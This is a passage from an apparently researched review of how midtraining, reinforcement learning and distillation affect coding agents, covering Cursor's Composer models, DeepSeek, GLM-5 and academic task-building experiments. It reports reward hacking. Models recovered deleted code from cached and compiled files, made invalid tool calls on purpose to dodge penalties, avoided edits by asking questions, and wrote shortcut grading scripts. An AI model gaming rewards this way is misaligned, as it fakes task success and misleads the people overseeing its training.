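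Cursor's results don't show how much of the gain came from midtraining and how much from RL. Separating the two would require scores for Kimi K2.5 with midtraining but no RL, and with the same RL but no midtraining. The researchers published neither, in the main text of their report or in its appendices. Rush reports that RL raised both the average score and the best result from several attempts, so RL contributed to the gain.

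### Better prediction before RL, higher reward after it

The best evidence on the link between the two stages is an experiment in which Cursor gave a model three different amounts of midtraining. The versions with lower loss (the average penalty for errors in predicting code) earned higher rewards in RL. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, is much smaller than Kimi K2.5. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, roughly a tenth as many as Kimi K2.5 uses.

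Because all three versions went through the same SFT and RL, the differences in reward should come from midtraining. This comparison is much better evidence than one between two commercial models, which usually differ in many ways. It supports the view that a better base model makes the same RL more productive, or at least lets it end at a higher reward.

With only three versions, though, the rewards would have come out in the predicted order one time in six by chance. Three runs are too few to support Rush's claim that better base knowledge "reliably" leads to a better agent. The researchers also measured reward on RL tasks, and a higher reward doesn't always mean a better score on long, unfamiliar work.

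The experiment also doesn't show whether midtraining made RL more effective or the two gains just added up. To tell these apart, we would need each version's score before and after RL.

The experiment also did not test whether using the extra computation for more RL would have helped more. The Carnegie Mellon study is better evidence on that point because it held total computation equal, but it studied reasoning problems, not work in large codebases.

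The rule also seems to have a limit. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over the model that best predicted Cursor's code, so its researchers evidently did not consider loss sufficient for comparing models from different companies.

### Twenty times more RL on one pretrained model

The step from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 comes closer to isolating the effect of RL. Cursor made Composer 1 by specialising a mixture-of-experts model through RL. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) describes scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model, with post-training using more computation than the base model's pretraining.

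In Cursor's later tests, Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on CursorBench, 9.0 higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 higher on Terminal-Bench. Better pretraining can't explain these gains, since both were built on the same pretrained model. But the gains are fairly modest for a twentyfold increase in RL. That is a little more than four doublings, so if the gains came evenly, each doubling added about 1.4 points on CursorBench.

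RL was not the only change, however. Composer 1.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, which Cursor calls "critical to the model's intelligence," and it can summarise its own work when it runs out of context. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra computation available at run time. RL trained the model to use that computation well, so the two effects are hard to separate, as in Ord's comparison of Claude models. Two released models are also not enough to prove that more RL brings "predictable intelligence improvements," as Cursor claims in its announcement, although its staff may have seen a predictable relationship in their training curves.

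The next step, from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, brought a much larger gain of 17.1 points on CursorBench and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training* summarises the progression as more RL for Composer 1.5 and then added midtraining for Composer 2, but omits the change of starting model. Composer 1.5 kept Composer 1's pretrained model, which was in use before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 combined a new starting model, new midtraining and a new RL run, and any one of them could account for most of the gain.

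### Feature deletion and other synthetic tasks

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so a new pretrained model can't explain its gains. Most of the changes that Cursor describes concern RL. Later in training, the model was solving most of its tasks and had little left to learn from them. Cursor responded by selecting and creating harder tasks throughout the run, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

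One way of making them is feature deletion. Suppose a real project can export reports as spreadsheets and as PDF files, and has tests for both:

1. An agent receives the project and deletes the code for PDF export, while keeping everything else working.
2. The PDF tests now fail and the other tests still pass.
3. The model in training has to build PDF export again.
4. The tests decide whether it has succeeded, which gives RL a reward that a program can check.

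This method avoids the shortage of suitable pull requests that limits projects such as SWE-rebench. A single well-tested codebase can yield many tasks, and deleting a larger feature should make a harder one. The finished project also proves that a solution exists. But rebuilding a feature that has a full set of tests is better defined than most programming, because the agent doesn't have to work out what a user wants or decide whether the feature is a good idea.

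Some of the tasks had loopholes. In one case, traces of the deleted code remained in files that a Python tool had cached to speed up its checks. The model worked out the format of those files and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another case, the model found compiled Java code and decompiled it into readable code to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found both cases with AI-based monitoring tools.

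These workarounds took technical skill, and a programmer who had lost some source code might do the same. But the tasks were meant to teach the model to write a missing feature, and here RL would have rewarded it for finding the remains of the old one. The more often this happens, the less a rising reward reflects programming ability. Cursor gives two examples but doesn't estimate how common such workarounds were.

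### Feedback on a single step

Cursor also changed how the model learned from its mistakes. A rollout can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error, picks another tool and may still finish the job. The final reward will hardly reflect that mistake.

Targeted textual feedback gives the model a separate signal at the point where it went wrong. In this example, the method adds a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and compares what the model would do with and without it. If the model has a 30% probability of calling the missing tool without the hint and 2% with it, training moves the 30% towards 2%, for that turn only, so that the model learns to avoid the mistake without the hint.

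If $c$ is the model's context before that turn, the combined training loss could take this form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, \text{hint})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary RL objective over the whole rollout. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the correction's weight. The version with the hint acts as a teacher for the version without it. Cursor applied the method to tool errors and to matters such as coding style and communication.

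This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with better information. Composer 2.5's "RL" therefore included some imitation, and comparing it with Composer 2 can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the new tasks. Cursor hasn't published a version trained with only one of them.

### What Composer 2.5 gained

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports a CursorBench score of 63.2 for Composer 2.5, only 1.9 points above Composer 2's published result, but the two scores may not be comparable because Cursor revises the benchmark. Build Fast with AI (2026), a website that reviews AI products, reports a SWE-bench Multilingual score of 79.8% for Composer 2.5, 6.1 points above Composer 2. If that figure is right, Composer 2.5 also clearly beat the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5, which Composer 2 had barely passed.

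Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluation company, combines three tests of coding agents into one index, on which Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's, both at very high reasoning settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that both rivals scored below Composer 2.5 when Artificial Analysis ran them in Cursor's harness. This fits the suspicion that Kimi K2.5 lost points because it had not trained in that harness. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting, so its score probably didn't come from unusually heavy run-time computation.

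A good part of the improvement may come from more training. handyai (2026), a secondary source, reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor contributed 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5. We can compare this with Robinson's figure for Composer 2 because both models started from the same checkpoint. If Kimi K2.5 took 1 unit of computation, Cursor added about 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5, nearly twice as much. The number of synthetic tasks grew much faster than the computation, so many of them probably replaced other tasks.

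Cursor also changed its midtraining, including the optimiser, the method that turns errors into changes to the weights. So although Composer 2 and 2.5 started from the same checkpoint, the difference between them is the combined effect of more computation, harder tasks, textual feedback and different midtraining.

### Reinforcement learning from users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, provides the cleanest before-and-after test of RL in the series, though a small one. It describes training on real conversations, because simulated environments can copy a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer's behavior. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then checks the new version on benchmarks, including CursorBench, and releases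 it if performance hasn't dropped seriously. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor A/B tested this on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions during the same period. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Both versions had the same pretraining and were used by real customers, so this is good evidence that RL caused the improvement. But the effect on quality was small, and most interactions were short. Users usually gave feedback within an hour, so the test provides little evidence about work that takes a person a full day.

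The model exploited its rewards even with real users. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make an invalid call to avoid the penalty when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users, who complain when the work doesn't get done, than in a simulation, where cheating looks like a higher score.

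### The move to training from scratch

When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported that the model used ten to twenty times as much and was similar in size to Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models. Cursor intended it for work beyond coding and expected to release it within weeks.

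Grok 4.5, the companies' first joint model, came out in July 2026 and fits that description. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* describes a broader training mixture than Composer 2.5's, with research papers and other professional work added. No Composer 3 seems to have followed by early December. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed Cursor itself Grok Build on November 30, which also made the Composer name less likely to continue.

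Cursor's new approach of training from scratch gives its researchers control over every stage, but it makes their results harder for outsiders to interpret. Anyone can run Kimi K2.5, the public model that Composer 2.5 was built on, and compare the two. Outsiders can only compare a model trained from scratch with earlier models, which also differ in their pretraining.

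## Open-weight laboratories: what the technical reports of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Xiaomi show

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), Moonshot (Kimi K2.5) and Xiaomi (MiMo) let anyone download their models' weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish technical reports that cover training from the pretraining corpus to the last stage of RL, in far more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google disclose. A few comparisons in these reports keep the base model or even the finished weights fixed, but most are between successive releases, and the company changed nearly everything from one to the next.

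### DeepSeek-V3.2: more reinforcement learning on an existing base

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek built V3.2 from a base checkpoint of its earlier model V3.1-Terminus. It trained the checkpoint to use sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. This training used about 946 billion tokens, with the same data mixture as V3.1-Terminus's long-context training. DeepSeek then gave the resulting model, V3.2-Exp, the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus. The two models performed about equally on benchmarks and in ChatbotArena, where users vote between anonymous answers.

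So training on nearly a trillion more tokens made no visible difference. The comparison is fairly clean, but it's weak evidence against midtraining in general, because the tokens contained no new kind of material and DeepSeek added them to reduce the compute needed to process long inputs. The extra training may also have offset some loss from attending to fewer tokens.

For the final V3.2, DeepSeek kept the architecture and greatly expanded post-training. It spent more than 10% as much computation on this stage as on pretraining, compared with the 1% that Epoch AI considers typical before September 2024. There were about 85,000 RL tasks:

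- 24,667 were coding tasks from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. DeepSeek started from millions of reported issues and the pull requests that fixed them, and applied much the same test-based check as SWE-rebench.
- 50,275 required searching the web.
- 5,908 were problems in mathematics, logic and data science that the model solved by running code.
- 4,417 came from 1,827 invented environments, such as one for planning a trip under a set of budget rules. DeepSeek kept an invented task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

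V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. DeepSeek credits the model's reasoning results to the additional RL and reports consistent improvement as the RL budget grew. Comparing V3.2 with V3.2-Exp would be an excellent test of whether the additional RL also improved coding, since the two share an architecture and apparently a base model, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives no coding-agent scores for V3.2-Exp.

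DeepSeek did run one experiment from a fixed checkpoint. It took V3.2 after SFT and ran RL only on the invented tasks, with written-out reasoning switched off. The model improved substantially on three benchmarks of general tool use. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training by RL had covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that RL on environments can raise an agent's ability without changing the base model, and that the gain depends on which environments the developer uses. But none of the three benchmarks tests software engineering, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 24,667 coding tasks contributed.

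DeepSeek also used RL to produce data for imitation. It first used large amounts of RL to train specialist models in six fields, including agentic coding. The specialists then generated training data for the general model. Models trained on that data performed nearly as well as the specialists, and further RL closed the remaining gap. The gain from the last round of RL alone therefore understates what RL contributed, as it does with OpenAI's reported reuse of old RL logs.

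### DeepSeek-V4: a new base and a new final stage

With V4, DeepSeek changed almost every ingredient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining | inherited from V3.1-Terminus | new, 32 trillion tokens | new, 33 trillion tokens |
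| Longest input | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Final training stage | RL on all fields together | distillation from specialists | distillation from specialists |

DeepSeek also added agentic data to midtraining, introduced a format for tool calls that reduced errors, and let the model keep its earlier reasoning when a user sends another message, whereas V3.2 had discarded it.

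The new final stage is on-policy distillation. As before, each specialist goes through SFT and then RL. The general model, the student, then attempts tasks itself, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. For $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$ with weights $w_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

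The KL term is the same measure of difference used in Cursor's textual feedback, but here the teachers are more than ten separate models. The student learns from its own attempts, so it gets corrections in the situations it encounters, including those that follow its own mistakes.

DeepSeek therefore ran no conventional RL on the student in the final stage. The student's agentic skill still came partly from RL, through the specialists.

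DeepSeek's scores with and without written-out reasoning narrow the possibilities a little. V4's reasoning scores below use its maximum effort setting.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, no reasoning | 72.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, reasoning | 73.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, no reasoning | 68.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, reasoning | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
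| Terminal-Bench 2.0, no reasoning | 37.1 | 49.1 | 59.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, reasoning | 46.4 | 56.9 | 67.9 |

Without reasoning, V4-Pro scores only 1.5 and 0.9 points higher than V3.2 on the two bug-fixing benchmarks, although it has more than twice as many parameters and a new pretraining run. Nearly all of its improvement appears when it reasons at length. DeepSeek trained the specialists for the maximum setting with longer contexts and weaker length penalties, whereas it deliberately trained V3.2 to be brief. The gain could come from that RL or from the extra computation at run time. A better base model evidently did little for these benchmarks on its own, but it may also have made the longer reasoning more productive.

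On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, V4-Pro gained 22.0 points over V3.2 without reasoning and 21.5 with it, so longer reasoning can't be the main cause of the gain. Model size seems to matter here. V4-Flash and V4-Pro had similar training, but V4-Pro, the larger model, scored 10.0 points higher without reasoning and 11.0 higher with it. On SWE-bench Verified, the differences were −0.1 and 1.6 points.

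Size explains only part of the Terminal-Bench gain, because V4-Flash also beat V3.2 by more than 10 points with about a third as many active parameters. The rest could come from data, post-training or the test conditions. DeepSeek tested V3.2 in Claude Code with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and V4 in its own harness with a limit of 512,000.

V4's base models had mixed results against V3.2's on tests of writing short programs. V3.2's base model scored highest on BigCodeBench, with 63.9 to V4-Flash's 56.8 and V4-Pro's 59.2, but lowest on HumanEval, with 62.8 to V4-Flash's 69.5 and V4-Pro's 76.8. The biggest improvement was in factual knowledge. On one test of it, V4-Pro's base model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.3% for V3.2's and 30.1% for V4-Flash's. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on knowing how particular tools behave, which may be why the larger model does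 so much better on them.

### V4.1-Flash and the case for data

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that DeepSeek introduced no new post-training algorithm for this model, keeping the sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, and that the substantive changes were in the data. DeepSeek built automated systems for creating tasks and environments, and progressively increased the number of tasks and rollouts during RL.

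But the base model changed, so this does not isolate the effect of scaling RL environments. DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, with a new architecture. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash.

Comparing V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro is more useful. DeepSeek found that the new base model was about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5 to 10% better on held-out tests. If the two bases are nearly equal, better results after post-training would point towards the new tasks and rollouts. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE 1.1, while V4-Pro had trailed them at coding. This suggests that the new tasks and rollouts helped, but two bases with similar scores can respond differently to the same RL. DeepSeek also attributes the new base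 model's strength to better training data, so by its account data improved both during and after pretraining.

### GLM-5: twice the size and 10,000 software environments

*GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes a model of 744 billion parameters, twice as many as GLM-4.5. It uses 40 billion for each token, up from 32 billion. Z.ai trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, about 1.5 trillion of them in midtraining on increasingly long sequences.

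Much of the new data concerned software. Z.ai increased its unique code tokens by 28%. For midtraining, it collected about 10 million pairs of GitHub issues and related pull requests, which came to 160 billion unique tokens after filtering. For SFT, it built many executable environments and recorded successful attempts in them. When a recorded attempt included a mistake, Z.ai left the mistake in the text but excluded it from the training loss, so the model could learn to recover from the error without learning to make it.

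Z.ai applied RL first to reasoning, then to agentic work and finally to general behaviour. The agentic stage used more than 10,000 tasks from real software issues, spread over thousands of repositories and nine programming languages. It also used thousands of command-line tasks that AI agents had written and checked. Training in sequence can erode earlier skills, so Z.ai finished with on-policy distillation from its own earlier checkpoints. The risk of erosion is also a reason to be careful with scores taken after each stage.

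Z.ai published these results for GLM-5, its predecessor GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two rows come from its internal benchmark.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus-2 | 41.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code | 32.8 | 56.2 | 57.9 |
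| Finding code in a large repository | 47.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| Chains of dependent tasks | 43.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |

The size of the Terminal-Bench gain depends on the harness. GLM-5 scored 15.2 points higher than GLM-4.7 in Terminus-2 and 23.4 points higher in Claude Code. The gain was larger in Claude Code because GLM-4.7 did much worse there than in Terminus-2, while GLM-5 did equally well in both. Part of the effect of Z.ai's training was to make the model less dependent on its harness, which helps users but is different from solving harder problems.

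The chained tasks are the closest to long-horizon work. Z.ai split the commit history of large pull requests into a series of steps, and the agent must complete each one on top of its own earlier work. GLM-5 gained 9.3 points on these tasks but still scored 9.3 points below Opus 4.5.

### Keeping long rollouts usable

Long rollouts create problems that barely exist when a model answers a question in one go. Like Cursor, Z.ai trained asynchronously, so the model's weights could change several times during one attempt. For each token, Z.ai compares the current model's probability with the probability at the time when the agent wrote it:

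$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Training ignores a token if its probability has changed too much since the agent wrote it. Suppose the permitted ratio of new to old probability is 0.8 to 1.3. A token that went from 20% to 22% has a ratio of 1.1 and counts, while one that went from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 1.5 and is ignored. Z.ai also discards whole attempts that began under too old a version of the model, and attempts that failed because the environment crashed. Keeping the crashed attempts could penalise the model for good work.

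Other jobs on DeepSeek's computers can interrupt a rollout at any time. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that if the system restarted interrupted rollouts from the beginning, short ones would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write less. With a 10% chance of interruption each hour, for example, 90% of one-hour rollouts would finish without a break, but only 35% of ten-hour rollouts would. DeepSeek therefore records every token as the model produces it, so that a rollout can continue from where it stopped. According to the report, a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of running environments at once.

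A small fault can also ruin an RL run. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and the software has to select the same earlier tokens during training as it did during the rollout. When Z.ai used a faster selection routine whose results varied slightly for the same input, performance collapsed after a few steps of RL. A slower routine with repeatable results fixed the problem. The model, tasks and RL method were the same in both cases, so companies that report equal spending on RL may have got very different amounts of learning from it.

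### Comparisons that hold something fixed

These are the most usable comparisons from the DeepSeek and GLM series:

| Model | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp | post-training | sparse attention and 946 billion more tokens | about equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 after SFT | starting checkpoint | RL on invented general tasks | large gains on three tool-use benchmarks |
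| DeepSeek-V3.2 general model | base model | imitation of RL specialists, then more RL | slightly below the specialists, then level |
| GLM-5 before RL | SFT data | sparse attention and 20 billion more tokens | about equal |
| GLM-5 during RL | model, tasks, RL method | repeatable token selection | stable training instead of collapse |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | weights, harness | reasoning on | +9.3 on Terminal-Bench, +1.0 on SWE-bench Verified |
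| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | weights, harness | maximum reasoning instead of none | +8.8 on Terminal-Bench, +7.0 on SWE-bench Verified |
| GLM-4.7 | weights | Terminus-2 instead of Claude Code | +8.2 on Terminal-Bench |
| GLM-5 | weights, harness | corrected version of Terminal-Bench | +4.5 |

None of the rows gives a coding score before and after RL on the same base. The rows on changes in training show that RL works and that another model can acquire its gains by imitation, but they include no coding scores. All the rows with coding scores concern the harness, the benchmark or computation at run time. Reasoning or a different harness can change a Terminal-Bench score by 8 or 9 points without any training, which is more than half of GLM-5's gain over GLM-4.7 in Terminus-2.

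### Why comparing releases rarely works

Z.ai describes most of GLM-5's changes in size, data and training relative to GLM-4.5, but compares its scores with those of the later GLM-4.7. Some of these changes may already have been present in GLM-4.7, in which case they can't explain GLM-5's lead over it.

Even if we knew exactly what had changed in GLM-5, the effects would be hard to separate, because it combines a larger model, more code in pretraining, millions of issues and pull requests in midtraining, new SFT trajectories and new RL environments. Many of these also draw on the same data. A GitHub pull request can serve as plain text in midtraining, supply a successful trajectory for SFT, or become an RL task graded by tests. A company that gets better at collecting pull requests can strengthen all three stages at once, so the inputs tend to improve together.

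Tests also change between releases. DeepSeek lists a Terminal-Bench score of 63.5 for GLM-5.1, the successor to GLM-5. That is 7.3 points above GLM-5's score on the original benchmark but only 2.8 above its score on the corrected version, and DeepSeek doesn't specify which version the GLM-5.1 score is from. Both models are listed at 73.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Tables from rival laboratories show the Kimi models improving quickly. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek gave Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 35.7 in December 2025, Z.ai gave Kimi K2.5 a score of 50.8, and DeepSeek later gave K2.6 a score of 66.7. Over the same releases, the models' SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 71.3 to 76.8 and then 80.2. By September 2026, DeepSeek was using Kimi K3 as a reference point for the best open models. These scores are for finished models, so they can't show how much each stage of training contributed.

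Xiaomi presents MiMo-V2.6 as a result of scaled-up RL. Checking this causal claim would require scores for the same MiMo base model after a smaller and a larger RL run, with the same harness and reasoning budget. A better score than the previous MiMo's would not be enough, for the same reasons as with GLM-5.

### The distance from the closed models

In December 2025, DeepSeek thought that the gap between open and closed models was widening. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months. This is DeepSeek's judgement of its own model, and it does not cover coding agents.

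The gap between V4-Pro and leading closed models on coding depends on the test. V4-Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8%, but trailed GPT-5.4 by 7.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. DeepSeek also collected difficult tasks from its own engineers and kept 30 as a benchmark. V4-Pro solved 67%, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73% for Opus 4.5 with reasoning. It solved only two fewer tasks than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. This suggests a lag of roughly half a year on everyday engineering.

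The later V4.1-Flash may have closed the gap on standard benchmarks, but DeepSeek acknowledges that it still trails much larger models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where tasks require expert knowledge. Together with GLM-5's weaker results on chained tasks, this suggests that tests of single bug fixes understate the gap on harder and longer work. Open laboratories also train heavily on GitHub issues, the source of SWE-bench's tasks, so their models are trained more on that kind of problem than on most others.

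The methods in these reports closely resemble those that Cursor and SpaceXAI describe, including tasks built from repositories, asynchronous training and comparisons within groups of rollouts. The qualitative findings therefore probably hold at closed laboratories too. The effect of RL there probably depends on the kind of environment, and imitation probably transfers much of what models learn through RL.

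The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. V3.2's post-training used somewhat more than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, whereas xAI described RL at the scale of pretraining for Grok 4. If early RL brings the easiest gains, a laboratory that has done little RL will gain more from the same amount of additional RL than one that has done a lot. Spending on environments may differ even more. DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million to buy at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain found, while Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year.

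The open models also depend partly on the closed ones. For RL, Z.ai sought mathematics and science problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model it can use to identify which unsolved problems are worth training on.

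## Experiments that change the training environments

Large laboratories rarely publish coding scores from before and after RL on the same base model, but researchers working with smaller models often do. In the experiments below, they trained an existing model on a known kind of software task and compared the result with the original, so better pretraining can't explain the gains. Some of the gains came from RL, but the largest came from imitating a stronger model's successful attempts.

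### From a code change to a task

Like SWE-rebench, many projects turn pull requests into tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how they did this for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. A language model separates each pull request into the fix and the tests. The researchers discard changes that have no tests.
2. An AI agent takes the code as it was before the fix, adds the tests, installs whatever the software needs and writes a script to run the tests.
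3. The agent runs the script with and without the fix. The script must report failure without the fix and success with it. Otherwise the agent revises it and tries again.
4. A language model reads the script and rejects it if it never runs the software.

Letting the agent revise its work raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a sample of pull requests set aside for testing. The last check matters because the agent can cheat while building a task. A script that only searches a file for the text of the fix will tell the two versions apart, but as a grader it would reject any correct solution written differently. For 85% of the 320 pull requests in one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the versions apart, but about one in twelve of those scripts used a shortcut like this.

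The researchers started with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks, about 38 times as many as SWE-rebench has. An AI judge rated the new tasks' overall quality about the same as SWE-rebench's. Some have vague instructions, incomplete containers or tests that don't match the instructions.

Another project, SWE-smith, plants bugs in working code. Like Cursor's feature-deletion tasks, this avoids having to search for suitable pull requests. Chen and colleagues argue that such artificial tasks miss some of the complexity of real software problems.

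### What RL gained on repository tasks

Chen and colleagues used some of their environments to train Qwen3-30B-A3B with RL. They first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, then let it take up to 200 turns per attempt. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%.

This is good evidence that RL on environments can improve a coding agent, because the model learned from its own graded attempts and not from a stronger model's. The test closely resembled the training, since both used real bug reports in several programming languages, although the researchers had removed pull requests that appear in known benchmarks. Reporting the highest point on the curve also slightly overstates the result. The researchers don't state how many tasks they used or compare the run with one on fewer tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that having 800,000 tasks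 helped.

The environments also supplied data for imitation. A much larger Qwen model produced 500,000 successful trajectories in them, and midtraining Qwen3-Next-80A3 on these raised its score on the same benchmark from about 31% to over 46%. The imitation and RL experiments used different base models and probably very different amounts of computation, so imitation's five-point lead isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

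How researchers use a set of tasks can matter as much as the tasks themselves. In addition to the final reward, which is the same for every step, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, give the model credit for individual steps by running the hidden tests after every edit, in a second copy of the environment. For bug fixing, they calculate a progress score

$$\Phi = p - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[b>0] - 0.5\,b,$$

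where $p$ is the fraction of the originally failing tests that now pass, $b$ is the fraction of the originally passing tests that now fail, and $\mathbf{1}[b>0]$ is 1 if the agent has broken anything and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a fix should make four tests pass, and 100 other tests pass already. An edit that fixes two of the four but breaks one of the 100 raises the score from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395. The step earns a reward in proportion to that rise. If the agent later makes the broken test pass again, it regains the 0.105 it lost, so breaking code and then repairing it brings no net reward. The agent also gets a smaller reward for finding and reading the relevant files.

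Training with ordinary GRPO on 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench's successor raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 53.6% to 58.2%. Training with the step rewards raised it to 63.8%. On SWE-bench Pro, the model scored 30.8% before training, 33.9% with ordinary GRPO and 39.3% with the step rewards. On both benchmarks, the step rewards more than doubled the gain from the same tasks. The trained model wrote about half as much text as the original on SWE-bench Verified, so longer attempts don't explain the improvement.

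### Branching from the middle of an attempt

SPROUT, the method that lets new attempts start from saved intermediate points, also leaves the environments unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on the 2,115 tasks with the longest reference fixes in a filtered version of SWE-rebench's successor, and compared SPROUT with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) |
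|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

SPROUT beat GRPO by an average of 13.9 points, and each training step took 40% less time. Much of the lead in score comes from Terminal-Bench, where GRPO made the model worse. With GRPO, the model improved on repository issues, the kind of task it had trained on, but got worse elsewhere, so its average over the three benchmarks barely changed. SPROUT improved the model on all three, although it solved only four more tasks on DeepSWE.

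SPROUT's gain didn't come entirely from ordinary RL. For each task, the model makes two attempts from the beginning and six that continue from saved points. If both initial attempts fail, the model reads the grader's feedback, including which tests failed, and writes a corrective step to begin each continuation. The developers remove the feedback from the training text but leave the corrective step in, so the model learns to take that step without seeing the feedback. Like Cursor's textual hints, this trains the model to imitate a better-informed version of itself.

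The corrective steps may account for most of the benefit. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of the DeepSWE tasks with branching and corrective steps. With branching alone, it solved only 49.6%, not much more than the 42.5% it solved in a single attempt. If training works the same way, SPROUT is stronger evidence for the value of detailed feedback than for restarting halfway.

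### Tests that reject correct fixes

Checking that a task fails before the reference fix and passes after it shows that this fix can earn the reward, but not that other correct fixes can. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched SWE-Gym, a widely used set of 2,438 tasks built from pull requests, for tasks that reject correct fixes.

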